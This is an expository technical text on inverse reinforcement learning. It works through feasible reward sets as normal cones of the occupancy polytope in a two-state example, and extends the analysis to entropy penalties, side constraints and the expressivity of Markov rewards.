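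The reward (1, 0, 3/2, 0) satisfies both inequalities, since 3 ≥ 0 and 2 ≥ 3/2. Staying at x has a return of 2, while going to y and staying there has a return of 0 + ½ · 3 = 3/2, so the expert is right to stay at x. From y, however, staying would return 3 and the expert's action only 1. The expert's action at y is therefore suboptimal under this reward, but it doesn't affect the expert's return from x because the expert never reaches y.

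The pair (y, move) now has zero occupancy, so it contributes a third one-sided vector to the formula. The formula then has two free directions and three one-sided ones in a four-dimensional space, so V and A are no longer unique. V(x) is still the expert's value at x, but V(y) can be any number that is at least the best return from y and low enough that the return from moving to y does not exceed V(x). For the reward (1, 0, 3/2, 0), any V(y) between 3 and 4 works.

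Partial support does not always enlarge the cone. For example, if the expert starts at y, it moves to x and stays there, so it visits both states.

| Start | Shape of M | Policies that share a vertex | When the expert is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| x or y | quadrilateral | none | 3r(x, stay) ≥ 2r(x, move) + r(y, move) and r(x, stay) + r(y, move) ≥ 2r(y, stay) |
| always x | triangle | stay/stay and the expert | 3r(x, stay) ≥ 2r(x, move) + r(y, move) and 2r(x, stay) ≥ r(x, move) + r(y, stay) |
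| always y | triangle | stay/stay and move/stay | as in the first row |

When the process always starts at x, the rewards at y are less restricted but still constrained. Skalse and colleagues describe this situation for trajectories of an optimal policy that takes every optimal action. Rewards can vary widely in states that the process can reach but the policy does not visit, though the rewards for transitions into those states may have to compensate. For example, if r(x, stay) = 1, staying at y can have a reward of 100, provided that moving away from x has a reward of at most −98.

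### The larger set as a union

Two deterministic policies stay at x, and they differ only in what they do at y. The expert is optimal from every state under the rewards in the first row of the table. Stay/stay is optimal from every state if

2r(x, stay) ≥ r(x, move) + r(y, stay)

2r(y, stay) ≥ r(x, stay) + r(y, move).

The cone for a process that always starts at x is the union of these two sets. If a reward in the cone satisfies r(x, stay) + r(y, move) ≥ 2r(y, stay), the expert is optimal from every state. If it satisfies the reverse inequality, as (1, 0, 3/2, 0) does, stay/stay is optimal from every state. The two sets meet where staying and moving at y are equally good.

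Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, prove the general statement for processes with a fixed number of steps and a deterministic expert. The set of rewards that make the expert optimal from μ0 is a union of sets, one for each policy that agrees with the expert in every state the expert reaches from μ0. Each of these sets contains the rewards that make its policy optimal from every state.

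The discounted case has a short proof. Suppose the expert is optimal from μ0. Then it achieves the highest possible value in every state it visits. If its value in some visited state were lower, an agent could follow the expert to that state, switch to a better policy there, and obtain a higher expected return. Now take a policy that is optimal from every state, and replace its actions with the expert's in the states the expert visits. From those states, the expert's actions lead only to other visited states, so the new policy still achieves the highest value there. The new policy is therefore optimal from every state and agrees with the expert in every state the expert visits.

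For the converse, suppose that some policy is optimal from every state and agrees with the expert at every state the expert reaches from μ0. The two policies have the same occupancy measure and therefore the same return from μ0, so the expert is also optimal from μ0.

Lazzati and colleagues also describe the set another way. A reward belongs to it if, in every state the expert visits, the expert's action is at least as good as any other when the agent then follows any policy that matches the expert in the visited states. This test must hold for all such policies, whereas a reward is in the union if at least one of them is optimal in every state. The two conditions are equivalent because the test concerns only the visited states and leaves open which action is best elsewhere. In the example, the test applies only at x. It gives the inequality with 3r(x, stay) if an agent that deviates to y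 then moves back, and the one with 2r(x, stay) if the agent stays at y.

### Optimal from where?

The two meanings of "optimal" from the first section give two definitions of the feasible reward set. The older one, from the 2021 paper by Metelli and colleagues, requires optimality in every state, so it does not depend on μ0. The newer one, which Lazzati and colleagues propose, requires optimality only from μ0. The newer set contains the older one, and the two are equal if the expert visits every state.

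The two feasible reward sets differ whenever the expert leaves a state unvisited and has another action there. Suppose the expert's actions have reward 0 and one alternative in the unvisited state has reward 1. Suppose also that every other action in the visited states has a reward negative enough that leaving the expert's path never increases the return. The expert is then optimal from μ0 but not from the unvisited state.

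When the process has a fixed number of steps, visits count separately for each step, so the definitions often differ. At the first step, the expert can visit only initial states, even if it reaches other states later.

Lazzati and colleagues argue that optimality in states the process never reaches from μ0 is unnecessary if the aim is to train a policy with the highest return from μ0. It may also be impossible to check, since recordings of the expert don't show what it would do there. An observer who keeps the older definition without knowing the expert's action at y could retain only the rewards that are feasible whichever action the expert takes there. These are the rewards under which staying and moving at y are tied, and their set has no interior.

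Assuming only that the expert maximises its return from μ0 also supports the newer definition, because such an expert may choose badly in a state it never enters. Suppose the true reward is (1, 0, 3/2, 0) and the expert always starts at x. Its policy might be to "move" at y, because its choice there never affected its return. The older definition would then exclude the true reward, while the newer one would keep it.

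The older definition suits an observer who can ask the expert what it would do in any state and has reason to trust the answers. The expert's choice at y is then evidence about its reward, which the newer definition leaves out. Rewards that meet the older definition also make the expert's policy optimal from any starting state, and after a disturbance that moves the agent to a state it would not otherwise have reached. Much of the work on estimating the feasible set allows such queries, although Lazzati and colleagues consider them far from realistic in most applications. Their later paper, *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025), keeps the definition from μ0 and describes the earlier ones as more restrictive because they assume an expert policy in every state.

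If an observer has only recordings of the expert starting from μ0, the newer definition is the better choice because it uses all the information in the recordings and assumes nothing about behavior they don't cover. It has a disadvantage only when someone uses the reward with a different initial-state distribution.

### States that no policy can reach

In the triangle example, the expert does not visit y but other policies do, so rewards at y affect how the expert compares with those policies. If no policy can reach a state, the rewards there are unconstrained under the definition from μ0.

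Suppose we add a third state z to the example. Both actions at z lead to x, no action leads to z, and the process never starts in z. Every occupancy measure is then zero at (z, stay) and (z, move), so the rewards at these two pairs do not affect any policy's return.

The formula for the cone gives the same result. The cone contains the vectors −e(z, a), each of which lowers the reward of one action at z. A potential that is c at z and zero elsewhere adds c to both rewards at z and changes no other reward, because no action leads to z. We can therefore give the actions at z any rewards by choosing c large enough and then lowering each reward by the right amount.

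This does not work for y, because a higher potential at y reduces the reward for moving there from x, and the one-sided vectors cannot raise that reward again.

With several unreachable states, the argument uses a potential equal to c in all of them. This raises every reward there by at least (1 − γ)c, even if the unreachable states lead to one another. As Lazzati and colleagues point out, one can choose the rewards in unreachable states independently of rewards elsewhere.

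Reward space now has six dimensions, and the cone contains four free directions: two shaping directions for x and y, and the two rewards at z. M still has dimension 2. If the expert must be optimal from every state, the rewards at z are not free. Both actions at z lead to x, so the action the expert would take there must have at least as high a reward as the other.

### Using the reward from a new start

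Suppose a reward is inferred from an expert whose initial state is drawn from μ0, and is then used in the same process with a different initial-state distribution. Any reward in the normal cone at the expert's occupancy measure makes the expert's policy optimal from every state it visits under μ0. The policy therefore remains optimal for that reward if the new distribution starts the process only in those states. If μ0 has full support, the expert visits every state, so its policy remains optimal for the inferred reward under any initial-state distribution.

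When the expert visits fewer states, μE has more zeros and the cone is larger. If every state the expert visits under the new distribution is also visited under the old one, the new cone contains the old cone.

A recovered reward can fail when the agent starts in a state that the expert did not visit. Suppose the true reward is (1, 0, 0, 0), the observer sees the expert start only from x, and an algorithm selects (1, 0, 3/2, 0) from the cone. An agent optimising this reward behaves correctly from x, but from y it stays at y forever and gets a true return of 0, whereas the expert would have moved to x and got a return of 1.

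A single recording from y would exclude (1, 0, 3/2, 0) if the expert is optimal from y, because it shows the expert moving to x and then staying there. More recordings from x would not exclude it.

Skalse and colleagues remark that there can be no guarantee if the reachable states differ greatly between the old and new settings. The reward in the new states then depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias. Changing the initial-state distribution can cause this problem even when the transition probabilities stay the same.

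### Long-run average reward

With discounting, the initial-state distribution μ0 has weight 1 − γ in the flow constraints. If the agent instead maximises its long-run average reward per step, this weight disappears, and often the constraints no longer depend on μ0.

The condition is that every policy has a single recurrent class. A recurrent class is a set of states that the process never leaves once it has entered, and in which it keeps returning to every state. If there is only one, the process ends up there from any start, and the long-run frequency of each state is the same wherever it began. The frequencies μ(s, a) then satisfy

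(E − P)ᵀμ = 0, Σ μ(s, a) = 1, μ ≥ 0.

These are the flow constraints with γ = 1. The initial-state term is zero, so visits to each state equal arrivals. Summing the equations over all states now gives only 0 = 0, so a separate constraint must make the occupancy measure sum to 1.

The same duality argument as before gives the rewards that make the expert optimal:

r(s, a) = g + h(s) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − A(s, a),

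where g is any number, h is any function of the state, and A is nonnegative and zero wherever the expert's long-run frequency is positive. Taking the inner product with μ shows that a policy's average reward is g − A · μ. The function h has no effect on it, so shaping no longer shifts the returns at all, and μ0 appears nowhere.

States that the expert visits only on its way to the recurrent class have zero long-run frequency. The formula treats them like unvisited states, so a reward can be feasible even if the expert acts suboptimally under it in those states. This set of states depends on the policy and the transitions, not on μ0.

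The two-state example does not meet the condition, because stay/stay has two recurrent classes, x alone and y alone. Suppose an observer sees an agent follow stay/stay. If the agent starts at x, its behaviour is optimal only if r(x, stay) ≥ r(y, stay), since moving to y would not in itself reduce its long-run reward. If it starts at y, the inequality is reversed.

A small change to the transitions removes this dependence. Suppose staying moves the agent to the other state with probability 1/10. Every policy then has a single recurrent class containing both states. Regardless of the starting state, the original expert spends 10/11 of its time at x and 1/11 at y, and stay/stay spends half its time in each.

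## What if the expert's occupancy lies on a face instead of at a vertex?

In the examples so far, the expert was deterministic and its occupancy measure was a vertex of M. If the expert mixes actions in a state it visits, its occupancy measure lies in the interior of an edge, a larger face, or M itself. The formula for the cone still holds because it depends only on which state-action pairs have zero occupancy. Fewer pairs now have zero occupancy, so fewer rewards make the expert optimal.

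As before, the two-state process starts in x or y with probability 1/2 each, so a policy is optimal from μ0 exactly when it is optimal from every state.

### From inequalities to equations

Suppose the expert always stays at x and tosses a fair coin at y. Its occupancy measure is (2/3, 0, 1/6, 1/6), which lies on the edge between stay/stay and stay/move, the deterministic expert of the earlier sections. By complementary slackness, an optimal policy can use both actions at y only if neither has a loss. The inequality for staying at y therefore becomes an equation, while the one for moving at x stays as it was:

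r(x, stay) + r(y, move) = 2r(y, stay)

3r(x, stay) ≥ 2r(x, move) + r(y, move).

The reward (1, 0, 0, 0) no longer fits, because staying at y has a loss of 1/2. Raising the reward for staying at y by 1/2 gives (1, 0, 1/2, 0), which fits because both actions at y then have value 1.

The cone now consists of U plus nonnegative multiples of the single vector −e(x, move), so its dimension is 3 instead of 4. In general, if μE lies in the relative interior of a face of dimension k, the expert uses |S| + k state-action pairs and leaves |S||A| − |S| − k unused. Each unused pair contributes a one-sided direction, and U contributes |S| free ones, for a total of

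|S||A| − k.

These directions are independent because a shaping reward that is zero on all the expert's actions gives the expert value zero in every state, so the reward's potential is zero. In a process with 20 states and ten actions, an expert that uses two actions in five states and one in each of the others has a cone of dimension 195.

If the expert uses every action in every state, μE is in the relative interior of M and the normal cone at μE is just U. In the two-state example, both inequalities become equations, and every reward that satisfies them gives all policies the same return. An observer who assumes that the expert maximises its return must conclude that the expert is indifferent between all policies.

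The exact probabilities don't affect the cone, so an expert that moves at y 1% of the time has the same cone as one that moves 99% of the time. No reward in the cone makes only the expert's occupancy measure optimal, because the optimal occupancies always form a face, and any face containing μE contains the whole edge. As for any polytope, a reward in the relative interior of the cone makes exactly the smallest face containing μE optimal. Kim and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose such a reward r also made some occupancy measure outside that face optimal. Another reward in the cone, r̄, makes only the face optimal, so it gives the outside measure a lower return than the expert. Moving r slightly, directly away from r̄, keeps it in the cone but gives the outside measure a higher return than the expert, which contradicts the expert being optimal for every reward in the cone. An agent trained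 on a reward in the relative interior will therefore stay at x, but its behaviour at y is arbitrary.

The cone has a lower dimension than reward space, so almost any small change to the reward breaks the tie between optimal actions and leaves a deterministic policy as the only optimum. The observer can infer more from a tie if the expert is known to use every optimal action. Skalse and Abate call such a policy maximally supportive and show that it determines the reward up to the changes that preserve the optimal actions. Every unused action must then have a strictly positive loss, so the feasible rewards are the relative interior of the cone.

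### Return minus a penalty

Random behaviour has another explanation. The expert may be maximising

r · μ − f(μ)

over M, where f is a convex penalty. If f is strictly convex, this objective has exactly one maximiser, which can be a randomised policy even when no two actions tie.

The penalty usually applies to the action probabilities in each state. A convex function Ω of these probabilities gives f(μ) = Σ ρ(s) Ω(π(· | s)), where ρ(s) is the total occupancy of s. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that f is strictly convex whenever Ω is. They write the proof for all nonnegative vectors, but f is not strictly convex on that set because doubling μ doubles f. The argument works on M, since two different occupancy measures in M come from policies that differ in some state that both visit.

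Their characterisation of the feasible rewards, Theorem 4.5, uses the subdifferential ∂f(μE). This is the set of vectors g for which

f(μ) ≥ f(μE) + g · (μ − μE)

for every μ in the domain of f. If f is differentiable at μE, the only such vector is the gradient ∇f(μE). The theorem holds if some policy uses every state-action pair and meets any additional limits with room to spare. The expert is then optimal from μ0 exactly when r is the sum of a vector in ∂f(μE) and a vector in the normal cone at μE.

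If r = g + n, then g · (μ − μE) is at most f(μ) − f(μE), and n · (μ − μE) is at most zero. Adding these inequalities shows that μE maximizes r · μ − f(μ) over M. For the converse, suppose the expert is optimal and f is differentiable. A small step from μE towards any μ in M changes the objective, to first order, in proportion to (r − ∇f(μE)) · (μ − μE). This product cannot be positive, so r − ∇f(μE) lies in the normal cone. When the penalty f is not differentiable, the proof uses a theorem of Moreau and Rockafellar on subdifferentials of sums.

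When the penalty f is zero, the feasible reward set is the normal cone at the expert's occupancy measure μE. Otherwise the penalty shifts this cone by ∇f(μE). The shifted set is usually not a cone, because doubling the reward makes the penalty relatively less important and changes the behaviour. If f is strictly convex, an agent that maximises any reward in the set minus the same penalty reproduces μE exactly. The zero reward is in the set only if μE minimises the penalty.

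### Entropy

The most common penalty is negative entropy,

f(μ) = β Σ μ(s, a) log π(a | s),

with a weight β > 0 and natural logarithms. It favours policies that spread their probability over many actions. Since π(a | s) = μ(s, a)/ρ(s), we can write it as β times Σ μ(s, a) log μ(s, a) − Σ ρ(s) log ρ(s). Differentiating with respect to μ(s, a) gives β(log μ(s, a) + 1 − log ρ(s) − 1), so the gradient is simply β log π(a | s).

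This gradient goes to minus infinity as an action's probability goes to zero, which keeps the optimum away from the boundary. Suppose a process has one state, the expert always takes the same action, and another action's return is lower by A. Shifting a small probability ε to that other action lowers the expected return by εA but adds at least ε log(1/ε) to the entropy. The shift is worthwhile when β log(1/ε) > A, that is, when ε < e^(−A/β). If the expert already mixes several actions, taking probability from them reduces their contribution to the entropy. With more states, the shift also affects later visits. Both effects are at most proportional to ε, so the entropy gain still outweighs the losses for small enough ε.

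An entropy-regularised expert therefore uses every action in every state it can reach. If it can reach all of them, its occupancy measure is in the relative interior of M, the normal cone there is U, and the feasible set is

β log πE + U.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive the same set from the Bellman equation. The optimal policy takes action a in s with probability exp((Q(s, a) − v(s))/β), where v is the optimal value including the entropy term and Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

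r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Any function v is allowed, and each gives exactly one reward. A reward has |S||A| entries and the policy has |S|(|A| − 1) independent entries, which leaves |S| degrees of freedom, the same number as in v.

In the two-state example, suppose β = 1 and the expert stays at x with probability 4/5 and moves at y with probability 4/5. The feasible rewards are the solutions of

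3r(x, stay) − 2r(x, move) − r(y, move) = 2 log 4

r(x, stay) + r(y, move) − 2r(y, stay) = 2 log 4.

If the same expert maximised return alone, both right-hand sides would be zero. With the entropy penalty, we can infer how strong its preferences are from its action probabilities. Under these rewards, deviating once from stay/move in either state loses log 4, or about 1.39. One feasible reward is (0, −1.39, −1.39, 0). As β goes to zero, the right-hand sides also go to zero, and the set approaches U.

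Skalse and colleagues prove that a different model, the Boltzmann-rational policy, leaves the same ambiguity. Its action probabilities also grow exponentially with the actions' values, but these are the ordinary optimal values, with no entropy term for the future. The policy determines every action's loss, and the losses determine the reward up to shaping (and redistribution, if rewards depend on the next state).

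The two models can still imply different rewards for the same policy. Suppose the expert stays at x with probability 4/5 and chooses between staying and moving with equal probability at y. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the two actions at y must have equal value, so r(x, stay) + r(y, move) − 2r(y, stay) = 0. In the entropy model with β = 1, the same expression equals log(8/5), or about 0.47. The expert is less random at x than at y, so moving to x gives up some future entropy, which the reward must offset.

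### Penalties with a finite slope at the border

The feasible reward set reduces to a shifted copy of U only if the penalty keeps the expert's occupancy off the relative boundary of M. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a sufficient condition, that the gradient of f grows without bound near this boundary. Entropy satisfies the condition, as does relative entropy, which penalises deviation from a reference policy π₀ that uses every action. With relative entropy, the set is β log(πE/π₀) + U. The squared norm ‖μ‖²/2 does not satisfy the condition because its gradient, μ, stays finite, so the expert can still give an action zero probability.

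They compare entropy and the squared norm in a process with one state and two actions (Example 4.8). The true reward is (0, 2), the occupancy measure is just the pair of action probabilities, and U consists of the constants. With entropy and β = 1, the expert chooses (0.12, 0.88). The gradient there is (−1.13, 0.87), and adding constants to it gives every reward in which the second action is worth exactly 2 more than the first. (With only one state, they write the penalty as Σ μ log μ, which adds a harmless constant to the gradient.)

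With the squared norm, the expert chooses (0, 1) and the gradient is (0, 1). The first action has probability zero, so lowering its reward would not change the expert's choice. The observer therefore learns only that the second action's reward is at least 1 higher than the first's. Under the weaker preference given by the reward (0, 1/2), the expert chooses (1/4, 3/4), and the observer can recover the difference of 1/2 exactly.

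### Side constraints

Limits on the expert's behaviour can enlarge the set of feasible rewards even with an entropy penalty. An expert might have to keep Ψ · μ ≤ b, where μ is its occupancy measure and Ψ assigns a cost to each state-action pair. If Ψ · μ = b, the normal cone gains the nonnegative multiples of Ψ, just as it does without the penalty.

Example 4.4 in the same paper caps the probability of the second action at 3/4. The true reward is again (0, 2) and β = 1. Without the cap, the expert would take the second action with probability 0.88, so with it the expert chooses (1/4, 3/4). The gradient is (−0.39, 0.71). An observer who ignores the cap concludes that the second action is worth exactly log 3, or 1.10, more than the first, which excludes the true reward. The cap adds the direction (0, 1), so any difference of at least 1.10 is feasible.

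For strictly convex penalties, an expert under such a limit behaves as if it had no limit and the reward r − ξΨ, for some ξ ≥ 0. In the example, this lowers the reward by 2 − log 3, or about 0.90, for each use of the second action. An observer who ignores the limit infers r − ξΨ instead of r, if r − ξΨ is among the rewards under consideration. In a grid world with 36 cells and limits on the time spent in two regions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allowed nonzero rewards only in the 20 boundary cells. Ignoring the limits then gave an occupancy measure that differed from the expert's by 0.095 (the sum of absolute differences), while including them reduced the error to about 10⁻⁸. When rewards were allowed in all 36 cells, the error from ignoring the limits was 0.009.

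A limit can also make random behaviour the only optimum with no ties and no penalty. Suppose the two-state expert has the reward (1, −1, 0, 0) and may spend at most 2/3 of its discounted time staying at x. Stay/move would spend 3/4 of the time there. The best permitted occupancy measure is (2/3, 0, 1/6, 1/6), that of the expert that tosses a coin at y. The limit adds the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) to that expert's three-dimensional cone, which restores the full dimension 4. The conditions are now

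r(x, stay) + r(y, move) ≥ 2r(y, stay)

3r(y, stay) ≥ r(x, move) + 2r(y, move).

An observer who knew nothing of the limit would insist on equality in the first line and exclude the true reward.

### Continuous states and actions

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the entropy result to processes with a fixed number of steps and very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones such as positions and steering angles. Two bounded rewards lead to the same distribution of trajectories from μ0 exactly when they differ by shaping plus a change on a set of state-action pairs that the agent visits with probability zero. For example, changing the reward for a steering angle of exactly ten degrees has no effect if the agent has zero probability of choosing that exact angle.

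The rewards do not affect which changes are free in this way. Every entropy-optimal policy has a positive, finite probability density over all actions, so the same sets have probability zero under all these policies. In a finite process, the only state-action pairs with probability zero are those whose state the process cannot reach at that step.

If the two rewards must also give the same action densities in every state, visited or not, only shaping remains. Let h be the difference between the rewards and ψ the difference between their optimal values at each step. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is zero, and multiplying it by β gives

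0 = h(s, a) + E[ψ(s′)] − ψ(s),

where ψ(s′) refers to the next step. This says that h is a shaping reward with potential ψ.

### How much depends on the assumption

The same behaviour can support very different conclusions. For an expert that chooses the second action with probability 3/4 in the earlier one-state process, Theorem 4.5 gives the following differences in reward.

| What the expert maximises | Second action's reward minus the first's | The same, with a cap at 3/4 |
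|---|---|---|
| return | 0 | at least 0 |
| return minus half the squared norm | 1/2 | at least 1/2 |
| return plus entropy, β = 1 | 1.10 | at least 1.10 |
| return plus entropy, β = 2 | 2.20 | at least 2.20 |

The expert's behaviour in this one environment is not enough to determine which row or column is right. The entropy model gives a precise answer because it specifies exactly how preferences turn into probabilities.

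*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that, if the model is right, an observer can use log π in place of the true reward and still get the correct difference in return between any two policies, as long as the transitions and discount factor stay the same. The true reward and log π differ only by shaping. For the two-state expert with probabilities of 4/5, the observer can infer that the normalised return of stay/stay is exactly ½ log 4, or about 0.69, below that of stay/move. If the expert were a deterministic stay/move policy that maximised return alone, the observer could infer only that stay/move's return is at least as high as stay/stay's.

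These numbers are in units of β. Doubling both the reward and β leaves the policy unchanged, so van der Laan and colleagues set β to 1 by convention. They also treat the discount factor as known and assume that every action has a probability bounded away from zero. If an expert never takes some action in a state it visits, log π = −∞ for that action, and no finite reward fits the expert under the entropy model. An expert can also appear never to take an action when the action is rare and happens not to occur in the sample.

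In dynamic discrete choice models from economics, the agent sees a random bonus for each action before choosing, but the observer does not. The agent always picks the best action, so its choices look random only to the observer. If the bonuses are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are the same as in the entropy model. The precise answer then depends on the distribution assumed for the bonuses.

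The model can mislead when the expert makes other kinds of mistakes. Kim and colleagues study maximum-entropy estimation from several imperfect demonstrators, setting each one's β according to a declared bound on its suboptimality. They construct data sets for which these bounds alone guarantee that the truly optimal policy is almost optimal under every reward consistent with them. But under any reward that the maximum-entropy method selects, that policy is suboptimal by at least a fixed amount, however tight the guarantee. Maximum likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their common mistakes.

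## How do the cones divide reward space, and how is one reward chosen?

So far we have looked for the rewards that fit an expert's policy, but we can also start from a reward and look for the policies that are optimal for it. Some face of M is optimal for each reward, and every face contains at least one vertex, so the cones of the vertices cover all of reward space. Together with the cones of the larger faces, they make up the normal fan of M. A reward's position in the fan determines which policies are optimal for it.

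### A map with four regions

The quadrilateral of the two-state example has nine faces, so its fan has nine cones. The cone of each edge is the wall between the cones of its two endpoints, where the deterministic policies at those endpoints are both optimal. All the walls meet in U, the cone of the whole quadrilateral.

A reward in the relative interior of a face's normal cone makes exactly that face optimal, by the result of Kim and colleagues in the previous section. Every reward therefore lies in the relative interior of exactly one cone, that of its optimal face.

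Shaping never moves a reward from one cone to another, so we can draw this map in two dimensions. Let A_x be the stay/move expert's loss from moving at x, and A_y its loss from staying at y. Either can be negative when the expert is not optimal. As before, stay/stay falls short of the expert by A_y/2, move/move by A_x/2, and move/stay by A_x/4 + 3A_y/4. The optimal policy has the smallest shortfall, which gives the conditions in this table.

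| Optimal policy | Condition | Angle of the cone | Share of reward space |
|---|---|---|---|
| the expert | A_x ≥ 0 and A_y ≥ 0 | 102.6° | 28.5% |
| stay/stay | A_y ≤ 0 and A_x + A_y ≥ 0 | 48.2° | 13.4% |
| move/move | A_x ≤ 0 and A_x ≤ 3A_y | 106.6° | 29.6% |
| move/stay | A_x + A_y ≤ 0 and A_x ≥ 3A_y | 102.6° | 28.5% |

In the plane of A_x and A_y, the four walls are rays from the origin. For example, the reward (0, 0, 0, 1) has losses −1/2 and 1/2, so it lies in the region of move/move.

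The cones are infinite, so the shares in the last column depend on a distribution over rewards. Here the four entries of the reward are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. The part of the reward that lies in U does not affect which policy is best. Because the distribution favours no direction, the remaining part is equally likely to point in any direction in the plane of the quadrilateral, so each cone's share is its angle in that plane divided by 360°.

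At a corner of a polygon, the angle of the normal cone is 180° minus the angle between the two edges. From the expert's corner, the edges lead to stay/stay and move/move along the vectors

d₁ = (−1/4, 0, 1/2, −1/4) and d₂ = (−3/4, 1/2, 0, 1/4).

Their inner product is 3/16 − 1/16 = 1/8, and their lengths are √6/4 and √14/4. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore 1/√21, or about 0.218, which gives an angle of 77.4°. The normal cone spans 180° − 77.4° = 102.6°, or 28.5% of the circle. Stay/stay has the widest corner, at 131.8°, so its normal cone has the smallest share.

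The shares are the same for every μ0 with full support, because the edges keep their directions. If the process always starts at x, the expert and stay/stay merge into one vertex, whose share is 28.5% + 13.4% = 41.9%.

The discount factor affects the shares. With γ = 0, the agent compares two immediate rewards in each state, and every policy has a share of 25%. As γ approaches 1, the share of stay/stay falls to zero, because a patient agent would move to whichever state gives the higher reward for staying. It stays in both only if those two rewards are almost equal. The shares of the expert and move/stay each approach 34.8%, and the share of move/move approaches 30.4%.

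The walls between the cones have a share of zero, so a random reward almost surely has only one optimal deterministic policy. An observer who used this distribution as a prior would rule out 71.5% of rewards after seeing the expert's policy, and 86.6% after seeing stay/stay. With 20 states and two actions, more than a million cones divide the space, so their average share is below one millionth.

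### Which sets of policies can be exactly optimal?

A designer may want several policies to be optimal and all others to be worse. The fan shows when this is possible, because the optimal occupancies always form a face, and each face corresponds to a choice of allowed actions in every state. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states the same condition for policies that are optimal from every state. They must be exactly the policies that use only allowed actions, with any probabilities. So no reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

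The four deterministic policies of the two-state example have 15 nonempty subsets. Nine correspond to faces, and the other six are the two pairs of opposite corners and the four sets of three.

Stay/stay and move/move are opposite corners of the quadrilateral. Their midpoint, (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), is the occupancy of the policy that tosses a coin at every step. A reward that makes both corners optimal also makes this midpoint optimal, and because the midpoint lies inside the quadrilateral, all four policies then tie.

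In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use a pair like this to show that Markov rewards, which cannot depend on the history, cannot express every task. In their example, there are two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. In another example, the agent must always move in the same direction in a grid world, but can use any of the four directions. A reward that makes all four of these policies optimal makes every direction optimal in every cell, so an agent that changes direction at every step is also optimal. In general, if two deterministic policies differ in k states and both are optimal from every state, all 2ᵏ combinations of their choices are optimal.

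Their other kind of counterexample involves a state that the agent never reaches. If the process always starts at x, no reward can give the expert a higher return than stay/stay, because the two policies differ only at y. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) argues in response that such policies produce the same distribution of outcomes, so anyone whose preferences concern outcomes would be indifferent between them. This argument does not apply to the opposite corners, which produce different outcomes.

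Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, that every acceptable policy has a higher return than every unacceptable one, without the acceptable ones having to tie. In the two-state example, this makes the sets of three possible, because a line can always cut off a single corner. It does not help with opposite corners. The two diagonals of the quadrilateral cross at (3/8, 1/8, 3/8, 1/8), so under any reward

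¾ J(stay/stay) + ¼ J(move/move) = ½ J(expert) + ½ J(move/stay),

where J is the return. The first two policies cannot both be better than the last two. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives the general rule for this weaker requirement: it is possible exactly when the convex hulls of the acceptable and the unacceptable occupancies do not meet.

Miura also shows that several rewards, each with a minimum return, can pick out any set of deterministic policies whose occupancies differ from those of the rest. In this example, two rewards are enough: (0, 1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, 0, 1), each with a minimum normalised return of −1/8. Together they require the agent to move away from x about as often as it moves away from y. Stay/stay and move/move meet both minimums with returns of zero, while the expert and move/stay fail because each has a return of −1/4 under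 one of the rewards.

To test a given set, Abel and colleagues solve a linear program for the reward. All acceptable policies must have equal returns, and every other policy that differs from one of them in a single state must have a return at least ε lower. The program maximizes ε. If the largest ε is positive, the solution is a suitable reward, and otherwise there is none. Only these single-state neighbours need checking, for the same reason that the cone needs only one inequality per unused action.

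They ran this test on 200 random sets at a time, mostly in processes with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings some sets failed, and more failed when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Exactly optimal sets are rare. With four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies and about 2.4 × 10²⁴ sets of them, but if every policy visits every state, M has only 7⁴ = 2,401 faces, and each exactly optimal set corresponds to one of them.

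These limits also affect what an observer can infer. Suppose an agent tosses a coin before each run and then follows either stay/stay or move/move. Its average occupancy is the same midpoint, so an observer who looks only at visit frequencies would conclude that the agent is indifferent between all policies, even if it prefers to take the same action in both states.

### The cost of crossing a wall

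The fan also helps when the reward changes over time. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (Hidajat, 2026) studies processes with fixed transitions and a fixed number of steps, where an adversary can choose new costs for every episode. The learner's regret is the amount by which its expected cost exceeds the lowest possible cost. Earlier analyses bounded regret by how much the costs change, but a reward can change greatly within one cone while the optimal policy stays the same. For instance, replacing (1, 0, 0, 0) with (1000, 0, 0, 0) leaves the expert's policy optimal.

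Hidajat instead defines the face-crossing price as the smallest regret, under the new costs, of any occupancy on the face that was optimal before the costs changed. If the learner stays on the old face, its regret equals this price plus a selection error, which measures how much worse the learner's occupancy is than the best one on that face.

The main result is a way to calculate the price without listing the cones. An action's Bellman advantage under the new costs is how much worse it is to take that action once and then act optimally than to act optimally throughout. The price is the smallest expected total of these advantages among the policies that were optimal under the old costs. The section on the cone relates shortfalls to losses in the same way, but here the losses are measured against the new optimal policy.

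The same calculation works in the discounted example. The reward changes from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1), but the agent keeps following the expert's policy. The new optimal values are 2/3 at x and 4/3 at y. Staying at x once and then acting optimally has a value of ½ · 2/3 = 1/3, a loss of 1/3. Moving at y has no loss. Since the expert spends 3/4 of its discounted time staying at x, the total loss is ¾ · ⅓ = 1/4, which matches the gap from the linear program for the same reward.

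When the reward crosses a wall, the optimal policy changes abruptly, but the expert's shortfall in return grows gradually from zero. For example, if the reward changes from (1, 0, 0.49, 0) to (1, 0, 0.51, 0), the best action at y switches from moving to staying, but the expert's normalised return is only 0.005 below the new optimum. When the optimal policies are unique, the shortfall is at most the size of the reward change times the distance between the old and new vertices.

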